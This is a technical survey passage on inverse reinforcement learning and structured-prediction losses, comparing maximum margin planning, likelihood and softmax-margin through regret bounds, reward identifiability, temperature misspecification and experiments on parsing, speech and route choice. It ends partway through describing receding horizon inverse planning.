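For maximum margin planning with a linear reward, sparsity has little value at prediction time because the planner stores one weight per feature, however many trips influenced the weights. Sparsity is more useful for reward functions that compare inputs with stored examples.

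### How quickly training error becomes planning error

Fisher consistency describes what happens at the exact minimum, which training on finite data never quite reaches. Regret measures the distance from that minimum. Surrogate regret is the expected training loss minus its lowest possible value, and task regret is the same difference for the task cost. Hinge-like losses have an advantage when measured by regret.

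Suppose a driver takes A on 55 percent of days and B on the rest. If the learned rewards for A and B are tied, a planner may choose B, which is wrong 10 percentage points more often than A. The planner is sure to avoid that mistake only if the surrogate regret is smaller than its value at a tie. The table gives this value, with a task cost of 1, for this driver and for one who takes A on 51 percent of days.

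| Loss | Surrogate regret at a tie, 55/45 | Surrogate regret at a tie, 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Softmax-margin, ε = 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| Softmax-margin, ε = 1 | 0.0135 | 0.00054 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.0050 | 0.00020 |
| Task regret if the planner chooses B | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The hinge regret equals the task regret in both cases. The likelihood regret, however, falls by a factor of 25 when the task regret falls by a factor of 5. If A's share is 1/2 + δ, the task regret is 2δ, while the likelihood regret at a tie is about 2δ². The task regret can therefore be as large as about the square root of twice the likelihood regret.

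Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, prove that this difference is general. A polyhedral loss is convex and made of flat pieces, like the hinge loss. If it is consistent for the task, the task regret is at most a constant times the surrogate regret. For losses far enough from polyhedral, the bound scales with the square root of the surrogate regret. So when the surrogate regret falls like 1/n with n demonstrations, the task regret also falls like 1/n for a consistent polyhedral loss, but a square-root bound guarantees only 1/√n (*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, 2022).

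*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) finds the square-root rate for smooth losses. Softmax-margin is smooth at any positive temperature, so it also has this rate, but the constant depends strongly on temperature. Its regret at a tie is approximately 2ε exp(1/ε) δ² when δ is small enough. At ε = 0.1, this approximation holds only when the two routes are within a small fraction of a percentage point of each other. For less evenly matched routes, the regret is much closer to that of the hinge loss.

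The linear rate doesn't guarantee low task regret when the loss is inconsistent. If the demonstrator chooses among three options 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, and the costs are equal, scoring all three options equally gives zero hinge regret but a task regret of up to 0.1. More data can't remove that error. The Max-Min-Margin loss is polyhedral and consistent, so it has a linear bound and avoids this error.

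*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses via Convolutional Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) uses a variant of the Fenchel-Young losses to construct losses that are smooth and have a linear rate, two properties that once seemed incompatible. The task regret is at most N times the surrogate regret, where N is the number of possible predictions. This bound is useful with three routes, but N is so large for the 138 billion shortest routes on a grid of 20 by 20 blocks that the bound is almost useless in practice.

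### Averaging the hinge loss and the likelihood

Another way to combine the two methods is to take a weighted average of their losses. Shi, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction*, define

hybrid loss = α × negative log-likelihood + (1 − α) × hinge loss,

with α between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax-margin, this loss keeps the corner of the hinge loss for every α below 1, so it can still produce ties.

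Shi and colleagues give a condition for the hybrid loss to rank the most common output first. Either that output has at least half the probability, or

α > 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − 2p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. For the 40/30/30 driver, this gives α > 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Direct minimization gives a higher threshold. Starting from a tie, a small increase in A's lead changes the likelihood term at a rate of 1/3 − 0.4 = −0.067 and the hinge term at a rate of 0.2. The lead becomes positive only if

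0.067α > 0.2(1 − α), so α > 0.75.

At α = 0.6, for instance, the stated condition holds but all three routes still tie. The published proof raises the score of the most common output and lowers that of one tied rival. It then measures the new lead over that rival only, but another tied rival may now be closer.

If one of k outputs has probability p below one half and the others are equally likely, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 − 2p)/(1 − p − 1/k). *Conditional Random Fields and Support Vector Machines* (Shi, Reid and Caetano, 2010) conjectured that an exact condition would depend on the number of outputs, as this one does. Above the threshold, the lead is still too small. For the 40/30/30 driver, it is 0.074 at α = 0.8 and 0.194 at α = 0.9, compared with 0.288 for the likelihood.

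The error in the condition doesn't affect the main simulation. One class had a probability of 46 percent, and between two and nine others shared the remaining 54 percent equally. With α = 0.5, every case meets the corrected threshold. The hybrid and likelihood losses both had an error of 54 percent, the lowest possible, while the hinge error increased with the number of classes.

In another simulation, they generated 60 data sets that varied in size and in the proportion of examples with no majority class. The hybrid loss beat both pure losses on most of these data sets. But the hybrid had an extra setting to tune, α, which they chose from a range that included both pure losses, using separate validation data.

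They also checked real data for cases where no labelling has a majority. The task was to divide sentences into phrases, and a trained conditional random field estimated the probability of each complete labelling. In about 700 of 2,012 test sentences, no labelling had an estimated probability above one half. After training on the full training set, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.30 for the hinge loss, 92.15 for the likelihood and 92.17 for the hybrid. Adding the hinge loss to the likelihood made almost no difference on this task.

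### When a linear reward can't fit the scores

Fisher consistency assumes that the scores for each trip can take any values. A linear reward uses the same few weights for every trip, which can prevent this. For example, if A's feature counts are halfway between those of B and C, A's score is always the average of theirs. No linear reward can then score A above both, and for the 40/30/30 driver, maximizing the likelihood also produces a three-way tie.

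Maximising the likelihood can even produce a reward that predicts the driver's choices less accurately than another linear reward would. Suppose every trip offers two routes, and the only feature is miles of motorway. On 80 percent of trips, one route has one more mile of motorway, and the driver takes it 60 percent of the time. On the other trips, one route has five more miles, and the driver takes it 30 percent of the time. A positive weight predicts the wrong route on 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 46 percent of trips. Maximum likelihood gives a negative weight, which predicts the wrong route on 54 percent.

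Both methods nevertheless learn a negative weight. The likelihood gives −0.084, and the hinge loss with a task cost of 1 gives −0.2. Changing the weight moves the scores five times as much on trips with a five-mile difference as on trips with a one-mile difference, so the five-mile differences have more influence than their number justifies. A negative weight would be right if the cost of a mistake were proportional to the difference in miles, because its expected cost would be 0.78, compared with 1.02 for a positive weight.

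The paper on universal growth rates measures this kind of restriction with the minimizability gap, which is the lowest expected loss the allowed scoring functions can reach minus the lowest expected loss possible if scores could be chosen separately for each input. In the motorway example, the best linear reward has an expected likelihood loss of 0.688, while unrestricted scores would reach 0.661. The gap, computed from the unrounded losses, is 0.028, and collecting more trips doesn't reduce it.

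Ziebart and colleagues point out that, without regularization, feature matching still guarantees that behaviour drawn from the likelihood model earns the same expected reward as the driver's, for any true reward that is linear in the features. The guarantee doesn't cover a planner that always takes the highest-scoring route, or a driver who cares about something the features leave out.

Restricting the reward to a limited class of functions doesn't fix the hinge loss either. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of scoring functions, a loss that always selects the most accurate function allowed must also be Fisher consistent. When different kinds of trips share reward weights, the lack of a majority choice by the demonstrator on one kind can affect the plans for another.

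For example, suppose 60 percent of trips have the 40/30/30 pattern, and A has one more unit of some feature than B and C. On the other 40 percent, the driver chooses between two routes and takes the one with an extra unit of the feature 60 percent of the time. The driver's most common choice always has more of the feature, and maximizing the likelihood gives the feature a weight of 0.33. With the hinge loss and equal costs, the trips without a majority choice cancel the evidence from the trips with one. The slope for small positive weights is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the best weight is zero.

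None of this matters if some allowed reward gives every demonstrated route the highest score. *Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency* (2013) distinguishes consistency in this case from Fisher consistency, which must hold for every possible demonstrator. If the demonstrations are separable by a fixed margin, large enough weights bring both losses close to zero, and losses that low mean the planner rarely chooses a wrong route.

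## Which rewards the demonstrations can single out

So far, the temperature ε has been a setting of the training loss, but it can also describe how noisy the demonstrator's choices are. This noise is part of how demonstrations reveal the reward, so a demonstrator who sometimes errs can reveal more about the reward than one who never does.

### Noise behind the soft maximum

Suppose that whenever a driver faces a choice, each option's value gets an independent random shock, and the driver takes the option with the highest total. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer right tail. For an option with value v, the probability that its total stays below x is exp(−exp(−(x − v)/ε)), where ε is the scale of the distribution. The standard deviation is about 1.28ε.

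The highest total is below x only if every total is, so its distribution is a product:

exp(−exp(−(x − v₁)/ε)) × exp(−exp(−(x − v₂)/ε)) × … = exp(−exp(−(x − M)/ε)),

where M = ε log Σ exp(vᵢ/ε). The highest total therefore follows a Gumbel distribution as well, and its location is the soft maximum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives this argument for ε = 1 and also shows that each option wins with its softmax probability, which is exp(vᵢ/ε)/Σ exp(vⱼ/ε) at a general scale. As ε goes to zero the shocks vanish, and the driver always takes the best option.

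New shocks arrive at every junction on a trip. If they average zero, the driver's values satisfy the soft Bellman equations, and the driver takes each action with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/ε). Multiplying these probabilities along a route through a road network cancels the intermediate values and gives exp((w·φ(y) − V(start))/ε), the maximum entropy model of whole routes.

Economists have fitted this model since the 1980s, when John Rust introduced the nested fixed point algorithm. The algorithm maximizes the likelihood of choices made under Gumbel shocks. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that, for linear rewards, the algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning because both follow the same gradient.

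The two fields still explain the noise differently. Economists attribute it to unseen preferences, such as an errand on the longer road, whereas Gleave and Toyer treat it as random mistakes, which the model can accommodate because of its entropy bonus. Kang points out that no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish between these explanations.

At zero temperature, the model can't explain two people who make different choices in the same situation, unless the options tie. Rawat and Rust call this "statistical degeneracy".

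The hinge loss is also a zero-temperature loss, but it doesn't assume a perfect demonstrator. Its margin is a training device. If the cost-augmented score described a driver's behaviour, the driver would gain by departing from the route they chose. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that Ratliff and colleagues explicitly did not try to estimate the "true" reward. Maximum margin planning is meant to produce good plans, and it can do so with a reward that misdescribes the driver.

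### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

Suppose a motorway and a back road lead to the same place, and a driver takes the motorway on 75 percent of days. If ε = 1, the motorway's reward is higher by log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit this behaviour, and so do 11.10 and 10, but 2 and 0 do not. Because the driver sometimes takes the back road, the demonstrations determine the size of the difference in reward as well as its sign.

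This measurement depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose the same driver takes the better road 99 percent of the time at another junction. The reward difference there is 4.18 times as large as at the first junction if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, but 3.45 times as large if it follows a normal distribution.

When choices have later consequences, more rewards fit. Taking logarithms of the action probabilities and rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

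r(s, a) = ε log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and γ is the discount factor. The demonstrations determine π, but they don't determine V. Cao and colleagues prove that one can choose any function V of the state, and that each choice gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. The Pittsburgh network has about 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. If every action had its own reward, a policy would supply about 600,000 independent numbers for 900,000 unknowns, which would leave one free number per state.

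Changing V changes the reward by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number h(s), its potential, and adds γh(s') − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Without discounting (γ = 1), the additions along a route sum to h(destination) − h(start), which is the same for every route between those two states.

In the three-route town, for instance, a potential of 1 at the junction where routes A and B split raises the reward of their shared first segment from 1 to 2. It lowers the reward of A's second segment from 1 to 0 and of B's from 0.5 to −0.5, so the scores of A and B are still 2 and 1.5.

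In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) also let the reward depend on the next state. They prove that a maximum causal entropy policy with a known temperature determines this reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its average reward unchanged. For example, if a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, a reward of 0 when it is open and −10 when it is closed is indistinguishable from a reward of −5 in both cases. The theorem also covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who are more likely to choose higher-valued actions but value each action as if all their later choices will be optimal.

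### When the ambiguity matters

Potential shaping never changes the best plan in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour, but it can change predictions if the roads are altered to lead to different places. Setting V to zero in the formula gives the reward ε log π(a | s), which fits any noisy policy perfectly. In the three-route town at ε = 1, this reward is −0.08 for the segment shared by A and B and −2.55 for the first segment of C.

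Now suppose roadworks divert the shared segment so that it joins C halfway. Under the original rewards, the diverted route scores 1 and C scores 0, so 73 percent of drivers should start on the diverted segment. The reward built from log π predicts 92 percent, the same as before the roadworks, because it still includes the value of roads that the segment no longer reaches.

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators share a reward but have sufficiently different transitions or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. They contrast this with earlier work without an entropy term, where even well-chosen environments determine a state-only reward only up to an added constant and an unknown scale.

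Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which lets them pick a single reward from all those that fit the behaviour. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving wrong predictions for a new policy or environment. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalization to pick one reward, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one by least squares and proves finite-sample guarantees for it. Neither choice adds evidence about which reward is true. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterization to general state and action spaces, where potential shaping remains the only ambiguity apart from changes on steps that have zero probability.

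Linear rewards with few features leave much less freedom, because a potential then matters only if the features can express it. Net altitude gain expresses one such potential. It is the same for every route between two points, so route choices don't reveal its weight, and a penalty on large weights sets that weight to zero. Total metres climbed differs between routes, so drivers' choices can reveal how much they dislike climbing.

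### What an optimal demonstrator reveals

If the driver always takes the motorway and never errs, the motorway's reward could be higher than the other routes' by 0.01 or by 1,000. Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that share a given set of optimal actions. One can construct any of them by assigning a value to each state, then choosing rewards so that the optimal actions reach that value exactly and every other action falls short by any amount.

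The theorem assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. A reward of zero everywhere would make the back road optimal too, so the learner can rule that reward out if the demonstrator never takes that road. If the learner assumes only that the observed actions are among the best, any constant reward, including zero, fits any behaviour.

With limited data, a nearly perfect driver is almost as uninformative as a perfect one. The table shows the average number of trips one must observe to see the driver take the back road once.

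| Driver's temperature | Motorway better by 1 | Motorway better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 22,027 | 485 million |
| 0 | never taken | never taken |

In theory, a learner with unlimited data can tell the two rewards apart at any positive temperature. But a learner who sees 1,000 trips will probably see only motorway trips under either reward if the temperature is 0.1.

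### When nobody knows the temperature

The scaling identity implies that choices reveal only the ratio of the reward to the temperature. For example, the driver takes the motorway 75 percent of the time whether the reward difference is 1.10 at ε = 1 or 2.20 at ε = 2.

A quantity of known value can set the scale of the reward. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) models people who compare options that differ in both costs and payments. In its model of their choices, an unknown rationality coefficient, β = 1/ε, multiplies both the cost weights and the payments. Since the payments are known, their effect on choices could reveal β. For example, if a €2 toll on a motorway cuts its share of drivers from 75 to 50 percent and the rest take a back road, then without the toll the motorway is worth €2 more than the back road, and the temperature, 1/β,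 is 2/log 3, or about €1.82.

When several demonstrators share the same reward, their choices determine the ratios of their temperatures but not the overall scale. If one driver takes the motorway 75 percent of the time and another 90 percent, the log odds are 1.10 and 2.20, so the first driver's temperature is twice the second's. The baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead fixes each demonstrator's temperature before fitting the reward, possibly from a declared level of suboptimality.

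A demonstrator may also attend to some features more than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. A demonstrator who ignores a feature may not care about it or may not have noticed it, so the method collects more demonstrations with instructions to focus on particular features. It assigns those features a high coefficient in the new data and keeps the reward the same. The new coefficients are assumptions about how people follow the instructions, and the demonstrations don't verify them.

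Learning an unrestricted model of someone's errors along with the reward is even harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner biased toward jointly simple explanations always faces degenerate solutions.

### When the temperature is wrong

If a driver's temperature is 2 and the learner assumes 1, every learned reward difference is half its true size, but the ranking of plans doesn't change. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, a learner that assumes any wrong positive temperature still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly, for both Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. They also prove that, under these models, any other error about the demonstrator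 can make the learned reward rank some policies wrongly.

One such error is to assume a single temperature when the driver is more careful in some places than in others. Suppose the better road is worth 1 point more at each of two junctions, but the driver's temperature is 1 at the first and 0.5 at the second. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 at both infers that the better road is worth 1 point more at the first junction and 2 points more at the second. Under the learned reward, a mistake at the second junction is twice as bad as one at the first, although each mistake actually loses 1 point.

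Under a weaker standard, the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. By this standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. The model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator is not robust to any misspecification, even by this standard.

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous than a wrong temperature. If the learner assumes γ = 0.99 but the true value is 0.98, shaping that has no effect at 0.99 leaves a residue of 0.01h(s') at 0.98. This residue can be arbitrarily large because h can be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a wide class of models are not robust to even a small error in γ. The problem does not arise for undiscounted trips on a known road network.

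With little data, the assumed temperature can also affect the ranking. In experiments with a Bayesian method, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got the best results from small datasets by assuming a noisier expert than the true one. Overall, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality seemed safer than overestimating it, probably because a higher assumed temperature regularizes more strongly, which helps most when data are scarce. The paper leaves estimating the temperature from the demonstrations to future work.

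### The jump at zero

Lowering the training temperature for the same drivers has a different effect from observing less noisy drivers. Suppose one driver takes the motorway on 60 percent of days and another on 90 percent. For each driver, the table gives the motorway's lead as learned without regularization, with a task cost of 1 in the softmax-margin columns.

| Training temperature | Likelihood, 60% | Likelihood, 90% | Softmax-margin, 60% | Softmax-margin, 90% |
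|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 2.197 | 0.733 | 3.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.931 | 1.208 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.993 | 1.021 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both losses and all four leads change smoothly as the temperature falls. At every positive temperature, the two drivers' demonstrations yield different rewards, and each driver's share of motorway trips can be calculated from the lead. In the limit, both drivers' demonstrations yield the same reward, and the margin reflects only the designer's task cost. The likelihood leads divided by the temperature are 0.405 and 2.197 in every row above the last, so no information is lost before the limit. In practice the distinction can disappear earlier, because the softmax-margin leads differ by only 0.028 at a temperature of 0.01, and an optimizer that stops slightly short of the minimum can blur a gap of that size.

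## Comparisons on labelling, parsing and speech

Most experiments that compare these losses come from language processing, where an annotator's labelling of a sentence corresponds to the demonstrated route. The experiments described here date from 2010 to 2018 and use scores that are linear in the weights. Current systems are more accurate, but an experiment that keeps the data and features fixed can still show how much the loss matters. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary both the temperature and the task cost with a neural network as the scorer.

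The differences are small. Adding a task cost usually helps a little, and lowering the temperature has no consistent benefit. Changing the optimizer or regularization strength often matters as much as either.

### Named entities in news text

Gimpel and Smith tested seven training methods on CoNLL 2003, English news articles annotated with the names of people, locations, organizations and other entities. Every method used the same 1.3 million features, and the task cost was the number of mislabelled words. The table gives F1 scores over complete names and the cost scale that worked best on the development data.

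| Training method | Cost scale | Development F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | none | 90.48 | 83.98 |
| Structured hinge | 1 | 91.17 | 85.28 |
| Negative log-likelihood | none | 90.79 | 85.46 |
| Risk | 10 | 91.14 | 85.59 |
| Jensen risk bound | 1 | 91.05 | 85.65 |
| MIRA | 20 | 91.13 | 85.72 |
| Softmax-margin | 5 | 91.30 | 85.84 |

Softmax-margin performed significantly better than the likelihood, the hinge loss and the perceptron (p < 0.03). It also did better than the three remaining methods, but not significantly.

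At temperature 1, adding the task cost raised the test score by 0.38 points. At zero temperature, switching from the perceptron to the hinge loss raised it by 1.30 points, although the perceptron also had no penalty on large weights. With the task cost included, reducing the temperature from 1 to zero seems to lower the score by 0.56 points.

Most of that last loss may be unrelated to the temperature. MIRA, the margin-infused relaxed algorithm, processes one sentence at a time and changes the weights as little as possible while correcting the margin. Martins and colleagues show that the version tested here also minimizes the regularized hinge loss. MIRA scored 0.44 points higher than the subgradient method in the "structured hinge" row, and only 0.12 below softmax-margin. The two hinge runs also used different cost scales, 1 and 20, which at zero temperature amounts to different regularization.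 So either the optimizer or the regularization could explain the 0.44-point gap.

The development scores are another reason for caution. The hinge loss did 0.38 points better than the likelihood on the development data but 0.18 points worse on the test data.

Tuning may explain part of softmax-margin's lead over the likelihood. Softmax-margin was tuned over 24 combinations of regularization, cost scale and weight averaging, and the likelihood over only 6, because it has no cost scale. But the hinge loss was also tuned over 24 combinations and did worse than both.

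The winning softmax-margin run, with its cost scale of 5, also lies part of the way towards the hinge loss.

### One algorithm for the whole family

Martins and colleagues removed one of these complications by training every loss with the same algorithm. They used the same named-entity data and a similar set of features, again about 1.3 million. They also trained an English parser, and the table gives the percentage of words it attached to the correct word.

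| Temperature ε | Cost scale κ | Named entities, test F1 | Parsing, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (likelihood) | 85.48 | 90.76 |
| 1 | 1 (softmax-margin) | 85.54 | 90.95 |
| 1 | 3 | 85.65 | 91.04 |
| 1 | 5 | 85.72 | 91.01 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 85.55 | 90.94 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 85.48 | 90.91 |
| → 0 | 1 (hinge) | 85.41 | 90.75 |

The likelihood and the hinge loss score nearly the same on named-entity recognition and parsing, and the best result on each task comes from an objective between them. Increasing the task cost at temperature 1 raises the score by up to 0.24 points for named entities and 0.28 for parsing. Lowering the temperature with κ = 1 reduces the score by 0.13 and 0.20 points, respectively.

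But these effects are not separate, because changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the cost scale and regularization. The runs with κ = 5 and ε = 1/5 would be the same training problem if λ were five times larger in the second. The λ values tested were ten times apart, and the two named-entity runs ended up with the same λ. Their effective regularization therefore differed by a factor of five, which probably explains why one scored 85.72 and the other 85.48.

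That difference of 0.24 is as large as the gap between the likelihood and the best setting, so the named-entity experiment can't show that the task cost matters more than a moderate change in regularization. The evidence from parsing is a little stronger, because each pair of equivalent settings differs by only 0.10 points, while the best cost scale beats the likelihood by 0.28. The paper reports no significance tests for either task.

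The choice of optimizer also affects the test score. On the likelihood, L-BFGS, a standard method that uses all the training data at every step, converged after 121 iterations with a test score of 85.31. The paper's own algorithm scored 85.48 at the same regularization strength. The regularized likelihood has only one minimum, so the paper's algorithm presumably got its higher score with weights that had not quite reached it.

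### Choosing which errors to avoid

Auli and Lopez varied only the task cost, keeping the temperature at 1 and training every model with L-BFGS. Their experiment therefore compares the likelihood with softmax-margin but does not include the hinge loss. Their parser uses combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a detailed category that determines how it can combine with its neighbours. They trained it on 39,603 sentences and tested it on 2,407.

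The parsing experiments used task costs based on precision (the share of predicted grammatical links that are correct), recall (the share of correct links that the parser finds) and the F-measure, which combines the two. The table gives test results for models trained with a limit on the number of partial parses per sentence.

| Training objective | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
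| Negative log-likelihood | 87.80 | 87.12 | 87.46 |
| Softmax-margin, precision cost | 88.23 | 87.30 | 87.76 |
| Softmax-margin, recall cost | 87.62 | 87.51 | 87.57 |
| Softmax-margin, F-measure cost | 88.01 | 87.41 | 87.71 |

The precision cost raised precision the most, and the recall cost raised recall the most but lowered precision. These gains are no larger than those for named entities, but they are better evidence that the task cost itself has an effect. A change in effective regularization might improve a parser, but it would not explain why each cost most improves the measure it targets.

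They had first tried a simpler way of training towards the F-measure. A program that runs before the parser narrows down the categories for each word, and it sometimes rules out the correct parse, so likelihood training could use only 91 percent of the data. Replacing the correct parses with the best ones still available raised the usable share to 99 percent, but the F-measure on development data barely changed, from 87.40 to 87.46.

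The benefit of the task cost also depended on how many alternatives the parser considered at test time. The next table compares the likelihood with softmax-margin with the simple additive cost, which counts wrong and missing links. These models were trained with a much higher limit on partial parses.

| Search at test time | Likelihood, F-measure | Softmax-margin, F-measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
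| Few categories per word at first | 87.73 | 88.09 | 0.36 |
| Many categories per word at first | 87.65 | 88.58 | 0.93 |

A wider search helped the softmax-margin parser but not the likelihood parser. This may be because softmax-margin puts more weight on bad parses during training, including those to which the model already gives low probability. A wider search lets in more of these parses, so it helps more when the parser has learned to score them low.

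In a stronger system that combined the parser with the program that assigns categories, likelihood training reached 88.86. Training both parts with task costs raised this to 89.25, a gain of 0.39, which is less than half the gain for the parser alone.

### Speech and fingerspelling

In experiments first published in 2014, Tang compared the likelihood and the hinge loss on two tasks: identifying phones in recorded speech from the TIMIT collection, and reading words spelled letter by letter in American Sign Language on video. In both, a baseline recognizer produced a limited set of candidate sequences, and a linear model chose among them.

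The experiments used two task costs with the hinge loss. The standard cost from speech recognition penalizes a model for missing part of a true segment but not for adding false segments. Tang's overlap cost penalizes both. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Loss | Task cost | Fingerspelling, letter errors (%) | Speech, phone errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | none | 12.8 | 30.1 |
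| Hinge | standard | 12.9 | 30.2 |
| Hinge | overlap | 12.4 | 30.1 |
| Risk | standard | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| Risk | overlap | 13.1 | 30.1 |

The likelihood and the hinge loss differ in both temperature and task cost, and the table has no softmax-margin row to separate the two effects. A benefit from one could be offsetting a disadvantage from the other. The choice of task cost changed the hinge loss's letter error rate by 0.5 points, more than the difference between the hinge loss and the likelihood.

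Even the hinge loss's best result depends on one of the four signers. With the overlap cost, that signer's error rate fell from 23.9 percent under the likelihood to 21.9 percent under the hinge loss. The hinge loss was slightly worse than the likelihood for two of the other signers and tied with it for the third.

Minimizing the risk directly worked badly for fingerspelling, where training started from weights of zero. Tang suspects that a better starting point would help. Gimpel and Smith used one, and the risk objective did about as well as the best methods.

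Tang also simulated a perfect phone detector and then corrupted its output with wrong labels, shifted times, and false and missed detections. The hinge loss still did better than the likelihood, but only very slightly. The noise affected the features but not the training transcripts, so the experiment tests the effect of unreliable measurements rather than of an inconsistent demonstrator.

### Changing only the temperature

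Hazan and colleagues trained models to remove noise from small black-and-white images, keeping the task cost in the loss and changing only the temperature. The models trained at positive temperatures got 2 test pixels wrong, while the one trained at zero temperature got 109.

This result is more likely a failure of the optimizer than evidence against the hinge loss. For an image of 100 pixels, the exact soft maximum at ε = 0.01 is at most 0.01 × 100 × log 2 = 0.69 above the maximum. A model trained at that temperature minimizes nearly the same loss as one trained at zero, yet it made only 2 errors. The paper suggests that the corners of the zero-temperature objective may be the cause.

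The number of weights mattered much more than the choice of positive temperature. On similar 5-by-5-pixel images, a model with about 300 weights made 2 errors, while one that shared 4 weights across the whole image made 16.

### When some labels are missing

*Marginal Structured SVM with Hidden Variables* tests three settings of its two temperatures. The first uses the hinge loss for the visible outputs and averages over the hidden labels. The second uses the same loss but picks the single best completion of the hidden labels. The third uses the likelihood and averages over the hidden labels.

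The paper's data came from random models with 40 variables in a chain or 72 in a grid, and training used 20 examples at a time. The two optimizers were the subgradient method and the concave-convex procedure, which replaces a non-convex problem with a series of convex ones. The table gives the percentage of labels each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 trials.

| Method | Chain, subgradient | Chain, concave-convex | Grid, subgradient | Grid, concave-convex |
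|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, averaging over hidden labels | 69.20 | 69.63 | 74.12 | 74.08 |
| Hinge, best completion only | 66.87 | 67.91 | 71.96 | 73.38 |
| Likelihood, averaging over hidden labels | 68.75 | 69.03 | 73.51 | 73.62 |

The two hinge methods differ only in the temperature for the hidden labels, so comparing them isolates its effect. On the grid, averaging is 2.16 points better with the subgradient method but 0.70 points better with the concave-convex procedure. About two thirds of the apparent effect of temperature with the subgradient method therefore came from the optimizer.

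However, some of the effect is real. In a further test on the chain, the two hinge methods were almost tied when the hidden labels were easy to infer, but averaging was 2.84 points better when the labels were hardest to infer.

The hinge method with averaging also beat the likelihood, by 0.60 points on the chain and 0.46 on the grid with the better optimizer. These two methods differ in both output temperature and task cost, and the paper did not test softmax-margin, which would have separated the two effects. It also used the same λ for all three methods. Because a given λ does not regularize different losses equally, tuning it for each method could have changed their ranking.

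The result is still surprising, because the data came from a model of exactly the form that the likelihood assumes. The likelihood-trained model gave the test data a higher probability than either hinge method did, but it predicted fewer labels correctly than the hinge method with averaging. The paper attributes this to small training sets and predicts that likelihood training would do as well with enough data. In its tests, likelihood training did worse than the hinge method without averaging on small training sets but better on large ones.

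## Comparisons on route choice and other planning tasks

Route choice is a harder test of the two families than labelling sentences, because real drivers are inconsistent. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues compared maximum margin planning, maximum entropy and two other methods on trips people made while using navigation. The road graph has 200 million states. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, which left 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation from a two-week period.

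Training one worldwide model took 1.4 years of GPU time, so the methods were compared in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Kolkata, Manchester and Orlando.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and the receding horizon

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The method starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on the demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. A driver in state s therefore takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the score of taking a and then following the best route. The original method samples many rewards from the updated distribution, while Barnes and colleagues used a version that finds the most probable reward.

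This method is also related to Ng and Russell's margin algorithm from 2000. Rawat and Rust report that the algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards that are mostly zero.

Barnes and colleagues' own method, receding horizon inverse planning, lets the model driver choose at random for H steps and then follow the best route. One training update works as follows:

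1. A shortest-path search finds the score of the best route from every state to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, the planner applies the soft Bellman equations H times, which gives a probability for each action.
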